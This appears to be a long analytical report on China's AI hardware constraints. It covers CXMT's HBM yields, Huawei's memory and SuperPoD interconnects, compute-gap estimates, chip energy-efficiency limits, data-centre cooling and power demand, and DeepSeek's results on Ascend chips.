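CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026. ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that in April the company was still ordering materials only for samples, and cited an industry source who doubted that mass production would start that year. Production has since started, but Hindustan Times reported that only a fifth of the output is usable. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* gives a yield of 25% to 30% for eight-layer HBM3, but adds that some stacks fail later checks, so about 80 in 100 never pass. That would explain why both figures circulate. It attributes the failures to the stacking and to the vertical wires, of which an HBM chip has about 3,000.

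CXMT is also making small amounts of HBM3E. In October two people familiar with its plans told Reuters that limited production would begin within two months, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. They put the yield at 20% to 30%. One of them said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests.

Chinese chip designers have few alternatives to domestic HBM, which gives factories a reason to make it now even if they have to throw away most of their output. Foreign HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet.

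### Huawei's own memory

Huawei says both versions of the 950 use memory it developed itself, but it has not said who manufactures the memory. Epoch AI suspects that the PR's memory isn't HBM. In a supposed photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM, and the low bandwidth would fit something closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM common in phones.

The next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, more than the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's B300. It will reportedly still use a considerable amount of Samsung and SK Hynix HBM (unwire.hk, *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300*, 2026). If so, its bandwidth is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

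In February 2027 Huawei will present its own HBM design at a chip conference in San Francisco. The design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, and joins five whole wafers with hybrid bonds. Bandwidth also depends on the speed of each connection. Huawei has not disclosed that speed, the manufacturer, the yield or a production date. Bad dies cannot be left out when whole wafers are bonded, so if 90% of the dies in each layer worked, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would work.

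### The shortage outside China

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron earned almost all of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they cannot make enough to meet demand. CNAS reports that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so increasing HBM production reduces the supply of other memory by a much larger amount. Memory density has barely improved in a decade, so making more memory now requires more factories. Some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get enough new servers.

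SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could continue until 2030, and Micron's chief executive expects supply to stay well short of demand for the foreseeable future. The memory makers' financial results support these forecasts. SK Hynix's operating margin was almost 80% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

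Even Nvidia has to economise on HBM, although Epoch AI estimates that it gets about half of the world's supply. Its Rubin Ultra chip was first reported to have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB. Such a chip could hold caches for fewer users, but the same supply of HBM would be enough for about five times as many chips.

### More memory, but how much more compute?

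Epoch AI does not expect Chinese HBM to close the gap in production this decade. It calculates a company's compute output by multiplying the usable HBM the company gets by the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. The table gives Nvidia's advantage over Huawei on each factor if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The 2026 gap is therefore much larger than the 25-fold estimate, which includes Huawei's other sources of memory.

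| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The first row shrinks because SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to put 100,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI expects better yields. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so Nvidia gets more out of each gigabyte. Huawei could put less memory on each chip too, but it would need many more logic dies from SMIC. It also has to share CXMT's output with Cambricon, Alibaba and others. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

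The 2028 column is less certain than it looks because it depends on Epoch AI's guess that the Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB. With the original terabyte, the same HBM would supply only a quarter as many chips, and much of the ninefold advantage would disappear. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the gap is still more than 20-fold. The bandwidth row is probably the better guide for running models, and the gap in that row falls by more than half in two years.

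CXMT's money is the best reason to doubt Epoch AI's forecast. The company made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan ($8.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and held 285 billion yuan in cash, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026). Its new factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei could eventually double its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month. The Korea Times reports that CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. The HBM production that SemiAnalysis forecasts would use only a fifth of that. If CXMT devoted 30% instead, and yields and Huawei's share stayed the same, the memory gap would fall from 11-fold to about sevenfold, and the compute gap from about 100-fold to about 65-fold.

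However, CXMT earns this money from ordinary DRAM, which the global shortage has made very profitable. The company's gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5%. For each wafer it moves to HBM, CXMT gives up some of that income to make a product that needs more silicon per gigabyte and mostly fails inspection. It can afford the switch, but it has little financial reason to hurry unless Beijing insists or yields improve a great deal.

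## Cooling and electricity

A chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat, so a bigger AI machine needs more power and more cooling. A lack of either could hold a follower back. Electricity could also help a follower such as China, which is short of good chips but has a very large electricity system. If inefficient chips can do the same work using more power, cheap electricity makes up for part of what SMIC and CXMT cannot yet produce. How much depends on the energy each operation takes.

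### Why smaller transistors stopped running cooler

For about thirty years, chipmakers could shrink transistors, fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without making each square centimetre hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the rules for this in a 1974 paper, which the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. A transistor charges or discharges a tiny capacitance each time it switches, so

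power per area = transistors per area × switches per second × capacitance × voltage²

Suppose a new generation of chips reduces every length, and the voltage, to 0.7 times the previous value. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. But each transistor's capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its previous value, and the square of the voltage falls to about half. The effects on power cancel out (2 × 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 1), so the chip does almost three times as much work on the same power.

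This "Dennard scaling" ended because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts that designers take off the threshold voltage, at which it turns on. The thermal motion of electrons sets this 60-millivolt figure, so making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce it. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) found that supply voltages had roughly followed feature size down to the 130nm generation and then fell slowly or not at all.

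At a fixed voltage, the same shrink doubles the power per area if the clock speed rises, and still increases it by 40% if the clock speed stays the same. Chipmakers mostly stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s and used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this saves energy because two units at half speed can run at a lower voltage than one unit at full speed. AI chips, which have thousands of small arithmetic units, take this approach close to its limit.

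A follower with spare electricity and too few chips might instead raise the voltage to get more speed out of each chip, but the extra speed soon takes a lot of energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, for a simple 90nm circuit, a small gain in performance needed about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. The numbers for a modern chip will differ, but the curve of energy against performance has the same shape, and the cooling system has to remove the additional heat.

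### How far chips are from the physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives a maximum power of 700 watts and a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That peak relies on a shortcut for data with many zeros, and without it the peak is half as high. At the lower rate, 700 watts works out to about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum.

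The ratio greatly exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in one operation. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors, so about 480 would switch. Each switch needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, or random thermal motion would flip bits too often. At 100 times the minimum, the whole operation takes 1.4 × 10^-16 joules. The H100 uses about 5,000 times that, which is still a large gap but far smaller than 250 million.

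Wiring accounts for much of the rest. In the energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Smaller transistors do little to reduce this, since a centimetre of wire had about the same capacitance in 2022 as in 2007.

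Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for transistors and wires in a simulation. Their central estimate is that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, with a range of about 50 to 1,000 times. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the American electricity research institute EPRI, estimates that even if only a 50-fold gain remains, improvement at 30% to 50% a year would take 10 to 15 years to use it up.

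*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy per operation much higher, at about 0.1 picojoules, and says the best current systems are approaching it. That would leave only a sevenfold gain over the H100. The paper cites Ho and colleagues among its sources for this limit, but their central estimate for a 16-bit operation works out at about 0.003 picojoules, thirty times lower. The paper's minimum looks closer to what engineers can reach with familiar designs than to a limit derived from physics.

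Peak figures also understate the energy an operation uses in a working data centre. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic of one multiplication and addition, but 10 to 100 for the whole system. EPRI's numbers also imply that the whole system uses more than the logic alone. An H100 in a large cluster needs about 1,500 watts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, and training runs typically use 30% to 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. At 35%, each operation uses about 4.3 picojoules, and a multiplication with an addition, which counts as two operations, uses twice that.

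So an operator can save a good deal of energy without better chips by keeping its chips busier and reducing server overhead. A follower probably has more of these savings left to make than the leader, at least where its software is less mature. Both face the same limits of chip technology, and neither is likely to reach them before the mid-2030s unless the pessimistic estimate of the floor is right.

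### From the chip to the outside air

The H100's logic die covers 8.14 cm². If nearly all of the chip's 700 watts came from that die, each square centimetre would give off about 86 watts, around ten times as much as the same area of a kitchen hotplate. The heat passes through the silicon and a thin layer of paste or soft metal into a metal block pressed against the package. In an air-cooled machine, the block has fins and a fan blows air across them. In a liquid-cooled machine, the block is a cold plate, usually copper, with narrow channels for the coolant.

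Each layer on the way resists the flow of heat, and the chip has to be hotter than the coolant to push the heat through:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

Nvidia rates its B200, the H100's successor, at 1,000 watts. If the chip has to stay below 85°C and the coolant arrives at 40°C, the layers between them can add no more than 0.045°C per watt in total. A slightly uneven layer of thermal paste can use up that allowance, so assembly matters as much as the pump.

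Hot coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger, which keeps the two liquids apart. The building's water then flows outside to be cooled. Dry coolers blow air over pipes carrying the water, cooling towers let some of it evaporate, and chillers, which are large refrigerators, take over when the weather is too warm for either.

The flow that the system needs follows from one equation:

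heat per second = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,186 joules. If a rack gives off 120 kW and the water may warm by 10 degrees, the rack needs 120,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 2.9 kg of water a second. Warming one kilogram of air by one degree takes only about 1,005 joules, and a cubic metre of air weighs 1.2 kg, so air cooling would need about 10 m³ a second for the same temperature rise.

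| System | Heat | Water per second | Air per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 10.2 kW | 0.24 kg | 0.85 m³ |
| Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips | about 120 kW | 2.9 kg | 10 m³ |
| Rack that Nvidia announced in 2025 for 2027 | about 600 kW | 14 kg | 50 m³ |

The front of a rack is about 0.6 metres wide and 2 metres high. Moving 10 m³ of air through it every second would take a 30 km/h wind, and cooling a 600 kW rack would take a 150 km/h wind. The fan power needed rises with roughly the cube of the flow through the same opening. Air was enough to cool servers with eight H100s, but the densest racks need liquid cooling.

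Operators can avoid dense racks by spreading the chips out. A follower whose chips are slower and each draw less power may be able to keep using air cooling for longer, but this layout needs more floor space and longer cables. The longer cables are the more serious problem because chips working on the same job have to exchange data constantly.

### Water, and whether cooling can stop a follower

Liquid cooling itself uses little water because the same coolant recirculates, but cooling towers use a lot because they remove heat by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 litres. A site that gives off one gigawatt of heat would therefore evaporate about 36 million litres a day, as much as 120,000 people use at home at 300 litres each. Towers also need water to flush out the minerals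 that evaporation leaves behind.

Dry coolers use almost no water, but they need more land and more fans, and they cannot bring the coolant below the air temperature. If liquid-cooled chips can run with coolant at 40°C, a dry cooler is enough in most climates for most of the year. Cold, dry places, such as the site of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, suit this arrangement well.

Engineers measure the overhead of a data centre by dividing all the electricity it uses by the part that reaches the computers. The industry's average ratio fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, according to EPRI. Large AI data centres are usually below 1.3, and Google reports 1.1. The ratio cannot go below 1, so Google could cut its electricity use by at most another 9% this way. Even a follower with a ratio of 1.5 would use only about 36% more electricity than a data centre at 1.1 for the same computing,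 which is a small handicap compared with the gaps in memory or lithography.

Poor cooling can still slow a project down. A leak can destroy expensive chips, and a blocked channel makes a chip overheat and slow down, which can hold up all the others in a training run. Technicians have to learn to fill and filter the cooling system and test its thousands of joints. But pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and chillers are ordinary industrial goods that many countries make, including China, and making them requires nothing as exotic as an EUV machine. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei has cooling for over 100,000 chips at Horinger, which is some evidence of this.

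A shortage of cooling materials is more likely in the United States than in China. *The Weakest Link* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that specialised magnets in data-centre cooling equipment contain rare earths, and that China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. A Chinese export ban would hurt the United States, but fans and pumps can use heavier, less efficient motors that don't need rare earths, whereas HBM has no comparable substitute.

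### How fast the demand for power is growing

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew about 22 megawatts. Two years later xAI's Grok 3 took about 150, some 5% of the peak demand of the utility in Memphis. EPRI and Epoch AI split this growth into its causes:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

From 2018 to 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, while efficiency improved by 26% to 40% a year and runs became longer. The forecast to 2030 assumes the same growth in compute, efficiency gains of 33% to 52% a year (partly because training moves to 8-bit numbers) and runs that lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. Runs can't keep getting longer for much longer, because one that took more than about 15 months would be overtaken by a later run on better hardware.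 On these assumptions, the power needed for the largest run grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, from 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025 to between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. The central estimate, a factor of 2.6, gives about 9.5 gigawatts.

Sixteen gigawatts is over 1% of US generating capacity. EPRI considers the upper end less likely and does not model whether anyone could supply that much power to one run. The forecast also takes compute growth as given. If runs stop getting longer, companies may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger power stations, in which case the lower figures are more realistic.

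DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 3 megawatts of power. The model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. A follower that trains efficiently on a modest number of chips has no power problem. It needs a lot of power only when it tries to match the biggest American training runs or serve a great many users.

EPRI put AI data centres at 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and expected more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, including more than 50 in the United States. Chip production has since grown faster than this forecast implies. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents. At 1,500 watts each, these would need 35 gigawatts, but newer chips do more work per watt. Four years of efficiency gains at 26% to 40% a year reduce the total to between 9 and 14 gigawatts. EPRI's growth rate allows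 for only 6 or 7 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2026, for chips from all manufacturers. Either many of the chips will sit unused until power is available, or companies are securing power faster than EPRI expected.

The same calculation for 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, gives 20 to 38 gigawatts of new demand that year. Most of it would come from American sites if chips continue to be distributed as they are now, so the power shortage could return if the chip shortage ends.

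### Why speed matters more than price

A power plant or a transmission line usually takes longer to build than a data centre. Before a utility connects a very large customer, it has to check whether its lines and transformers can carry the load at the worst hour of the year, and it often has to upgrade them. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling on American Innovation* lists slow grid connections, too little transmission, shortages of transformers and switchgear, permits and local politics as obstacles.

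Companies will pay a great deal to avoid waiting for grid power, because delay can waste more money than expensive electricity costs. xAI's first Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. If its chips are useful for five years, each year of delay wastes roughly $1.4 billion. A year's electricity for the cluster, 150 megawatts at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, costs about $131 million. Even at three times that price, the electricity would cost far less than the delay. When xAI doubled the cluster, it ran gas generators on the site until the grid could supply the full 300 megawatts. Meta's Louisiana campus, which will need over 2 gigawatts, comes with three new gas plants.

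Operators can also stretch a limited power supply by spreading a training run over several sites, so that no single grid connection has to carry all of it. They can agree to cut their demand during the few hours of the year when the grid is under most strain, which frees capacity that sits unused the rest of the time. Replacing old chips with new ones increases a site's computing power without more electricity. A gigawatt can run about 670,000 H100s, or chips from four years later with 2.5 to 3.8 times as much combined computing power.

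The US government has tried to shorten the wait. Its 2025 AI Action Plan promises faster environmental reviews and opens federal land, some of it next to existing power supplies, to data centres. ARI calls this a strong first step but argues that central planning still lets China build data-centre infrastructure faster and on a larger scale.

China has plenty of electricity for large computers. American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, which implies a national total of about 4,000 terawatt-hours. China uses roughly twice that total and adds far more generating capacity each year. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce only a fraction of their rated power and need backup from storage or other plants to run a cluster day and night. Many of the best wind and solar sites are also far from the big cities, but distance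 matters less for training than for most uses of electricity because a training cluster can be built near the power source.

### Trading energy for chip quality

Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. If they are equally far behind in efficiency, they need 2.5 to 3.8 times as much energy for the same work, and a site using them would need that many gigawatts to match a 1-gigawatt American site using this year's chips. This estimate is crude, because chips' speed and efficiency don't always improve together.

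China could power large numbers of inefficient AI chips with little effect on its other electricity use. Huawei's estimated 2026 output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would need about 1.3 gigawatts if the chips were as efficient as the H100, or about 4 gigawatts if they used three times as much power for the same computation. Drawing 4 gigawatts all year would use 35 terawatt-hours, less than half a percent of China's electricity.

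The cost of electricity is also bearable, up to a point. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000 at 2023 industrial prices, a tenth of the chip's price. Powering the servers and cooling as well raises this to about $6,600. A follower whose hardware needs three times as much energy would pay about $20,000 for the same work. Electricity at half the price would reduce that to $10,000, offsetting most of the extra cost of inefficient hardware.

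Cheap electricity cannot make up for expensive hardware. By the earlier comparison, in which Huawei's price was a guess, a $40,000 Nvidia B300 does as much arithmetic as $136,000 of Huawei chips. If the B300 draws 3 kW, including its share of servers and cooling, five years of electricity at 10 cents per kWh adds about $13,000. Even with free electricity, Huawei's customer would pay about 2.6 times as much for the same arithmetic. However, a state that makes its own chips should consider their production cost, which excludes the seller's margin. Ho and colleagues point out that the cost of electricity is becoming comparable to that production cost, so cheap power is worth more to Beijing than market prices suggest.

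The main obstacle to using more energy in place of better chips is the number of chips a country needs, not money. Matching one B300 takes almost seven Ascend 950s, with all the dies and memory that go into them. With more chips, more data also has to move between them, which uses additional energy.

Plentiful power helps most with chips that already exist. A company with spare electricity can keep running old processors that a company short of power would scrap to make room for newer ones. It can also run smuggled, second-hand and partly defective chips that waste energy, and put them anywhere. Together these gains probably add a useful amount to China's compute, but each chip adds to the total only once.

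### Will power or chips decide?

CSIS makes the strongest claim for the importance of power. Its paper describes a "Watt's Law", under which AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, and the supply of power, not silicon, now sets the upper limit on new AI compute. Export controls would then gradually become less of a barrier and more of an added expense, because a rival could train its models on larger clusters of weaker chips.

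One difficulty with the formula is that the system's efficiency, which CSIS measures in tokens per joule, depends heavily on the chips' process node and memory, as well as on the software and the network. A country with three times the power gains nothing if its chips need three times the energy for the same work. The paper also quotes ASML, which has told investors that energy use could cap training. ASML has good reason to know, but also a reason to stress the point, since it sells the machines that make chips more efficient.

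The claim fits the United States in 2024 and 2025 fairly well, before chips became the main constraint there, but it fits China badly. ARI cites estimates that data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024 and 140 in China. China's data centres therefore used 61% to 76% as much electricity as America's, yet China has about a seventh of the AI compute. Most data centres in both countries do other work, and AI accounted for only about 15% of data-centre electricity use worldwide in 2024, so a country can have many data centres but few AI chips.

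If China set aside 50 gigawatts for AI, the amount EPRI expects in the United States by 2030, it could run about 33 million H100-equivalents at the H100's efficiency. Huawei would need 38 years to make that many at its 2026 rate. Other Chinese designers, imports and growth in output would shorten this a great deal, but for now the supply of chips limits Chinese AI companies far more than the supply of electricity.

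Power could still affect the outcome by slowing the leader. If American data centres got no additional electricity from now on, their computing power could grow only as fast as chips became more efficient, by at most about 40% a year, as operators replaced old chips with new ones. Starting from a seventh of the American total, China would then catch up in a little over three years if its computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. If shortages of memory and wafers held that growth to a factor of 1.5 a year, catching up would take 28 years.

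## Joining many chips into one machine

A follower with weak chips and plenty of electricity could try connecting more chips. This is difficult because chips in a training run have to keep sending one another results, and adding chips increases this communication.

### Dividing the work

Training repeats one step many times. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and work backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. These corrections are called gradients. The chips use them to update the parameters, then start the next batch.

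Engineers can divide the work of training a model by data, by layer or within a layer, and big runs combine all three methods. Dividing by data gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Dividing by layer works like an assembly line, with each group holding a few layers and passing its output to the next group. Dividing within a layer splits one large multiplication among several chips, which have to add up their partial results before the next multiplication can start.

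These methods need very different amounts of communication. Suppose 180,000 chips train a model with a trillion parameters in 100 layers, in batches of 60 million tokens, and 29,000 numbers carry each token from one layer to the next. Engineers split every layer across 64 chips and the stack of layers across 16 groups, so each copy of the model takes 1,024 chips and there are about 176 copies. With two bytes per number, each chip sends roughly the following amounts in each step:

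| Division | What the chips send | Data per chip | Time at 900 GB/s | Time at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Gradients | 4 GB | 0.004 s | 0.04 s |
| By layer | Outputs of a group's last layer | 0.6 GB | 0.001 s | 0.006 s |
| Within a layer | Partial results | 970 GB | 1.1 s | 9.7 s |

If each chip does 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, the arithmetic takes five seconds. The communication needed to split layers over the slower links would take almost twice as long. Engineers can overlap some communication with the arithmetic, but not that much. So they split layers only among chips with very fast links and use the slower links for other communication.

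### Seventy-two strong chips or 8,192 weak ones

The two speeds in the table come from Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Inside a rack of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others and receive 900 GB/s at the same time, even when all 72 are transmitting. For traffic that leaves the rack, each chip has only 100 GB/s. Nvidia accepts this ninefold drop and relies on software to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack.

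Huawei connects many more chips with its fastest network. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, using copper cables within a rack and optical links between racks, and gives each chip 400 GB/s of bandwidth to any other. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, is supposed to join 8,192 Ascend 950s, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and another layer of switches linking eight pods.

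| System | Chips | Link per chip | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | 2028 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | End of 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | End of 2027 |

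The SuperPoD figures measure something different from the others. According to Epoch AI, 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can put data into the shared network. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can cross from one half of the machine to the other, so outsiders cannot tell how much speed falls with distance.

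A cluster of 8,192 Huawei Ascend 950s does 4-bit arithmetic about as fast as 1,200 Nvidia B300s, but it fills 128 racks, while the B300s would need 17. Relative to its arithmetic speed, though, an Ascend can send about 7.5 times as much data into its network as a B300 can send within its rack. If the software keeps most traffic local, the Ascends should spend less of their time waiting for data.

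The large pod suits mixture-of-experts models best. These models contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips reduces the number of parameters each chip has to store and read. Huawei says 96% of the resulting messages are two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the width of its links.

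Nvidia could also build a system like this, but it has less reason to. Its stronger chips can keep heavy communication within a group of 72, and a larger system needs more switches and optical modules, which use power and fail more often. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell rack. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

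### Software and the share of peak speed

Software divides the work, schedules the communication and runs each calculation on the chip. Kernels, the programs for single operations, have to fit the hardware closely. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

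Epoch AI still puts Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's software ecosystem already mature and expects DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Both assessments could be right for different users. DeepSeek writes its own kernels and in September released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools, but a company without engineers who can do this work has to use what Huawei and DeepSeek provide.

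Software can improve very quickly at first. Shan, Quilici and Chen recorded a 100-fold speed-up in 26 days after DeepSeek V4 came out (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026). This mostly reflects how badly a new model can run on its first day, so early comparisons between chips are almost useless.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published measurements from its own service, which runs the V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950DT chips, and compared the chips with an unnamed competitor. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers from the hardware requirements in DeepSeek's code that the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, both Blackwell products. The table combines DeepSeek's results with the chips' specifications, as reported by 赵, 世界新聞網's *中國算力助攻 AI大模型獲利爆發* and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

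| Per chip | Ascend 950DT as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
| Tokens read from prompts per second | 33% |
| Tokens written per second | 42% |
| Revenue per hour | 37% |

The Ascend performed much better than its peak arithmetic speed would suggest. Reading prompts depends mostly on arithmetic, and the Ascend did it at a third of Blackwell's speed with about a sixth of Blackwell's peak, so it used roughly twice as large a share of its own peak. The difference for users is also small. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, compared with 205 on the competitor, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

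TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek raised writing speed per chip from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, partly by spreading the experts over 64 linked chips instead of 32. It also says that when both systems must answer each user equally fast, the Ascend produces only about 30% of a GB200's output, so the 42% in the table may overstate the Ascend's relative performance.

Some of the kernels have less room for improvement. DeepSeek's kernel for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, already reaches 98.5% of the available peak when reading prompts and 86.1% when writing. It runs at 425 trillion operations a second when reading prompts, compared with 1,350 trillion for the B200 version. Better programming cannot close that gap, though a different model design might reduce the amount of attention work.

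These conditions favour Huawei, since DeepSeek tuned the model and the software together. The published data cover only about two hours of service and omit what the chips cost to buy and run. Deutsche Bank estimates an 80% gross margin for the model on Ascend chips but treats this as an upper bound, because DeepSeek may pay less for the chips than other companies do.

All of this concerns inference, whereas training needs more arithmetic and keeps thousands of chips in step for weeks. Nvidia's chips have a long record of training at this scale. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, or about 40% of the chips' peak throughput. The evidence for Ascend is thinner. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's claim that 1,000 Ascend 910Cs were used to adjust all the parameters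 of a model that had already gone through its main training. That is a real test of the software, but at a far smaller scale than a leading training run.

A better test may come in 2027. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 that year, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. 赵 reports similar plans but says DeepSeek will use the next generation of Ascend chips. Deutsche Bank's analyst still thinks large-scale training depends on foreign computing power.

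Mixed hardware could make it harder to join many chips into one machine. Shan and Patel find that Huawei sells many versions of the 950, with different numbers of working cores and different memory, because only a fraction of its dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. When all the chips have to finish a step together, the faster ones wait for the slowest, so an operator has to sort the chips by speed or leave the faster ones partly idle.

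### The latency wall

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. A run of 60 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million needs a million steps. If each step takes five seconds, the run takes 58 days however many chips the operator adds. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives 20 seconds as typical for a big machine, and a million steps of that length would take 231 days.

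Adding chips can shorten a step up to a point, since each chip has less arithmetic to do. But the data still has to pass through every layer in order, and every exchange between chips has a fixed delay. As the arithmetic shrinks, the delays take up more of the step, until adding chips barely shortens it. Delays on a fast network are measured in microseconds, so 400 exchanges of 20 microseconds add only 8 milliseconds to each pass through the model. The minimum time for a step is therefore well below five seconds, but approaching it leaves a lot of expensive hardware idle.

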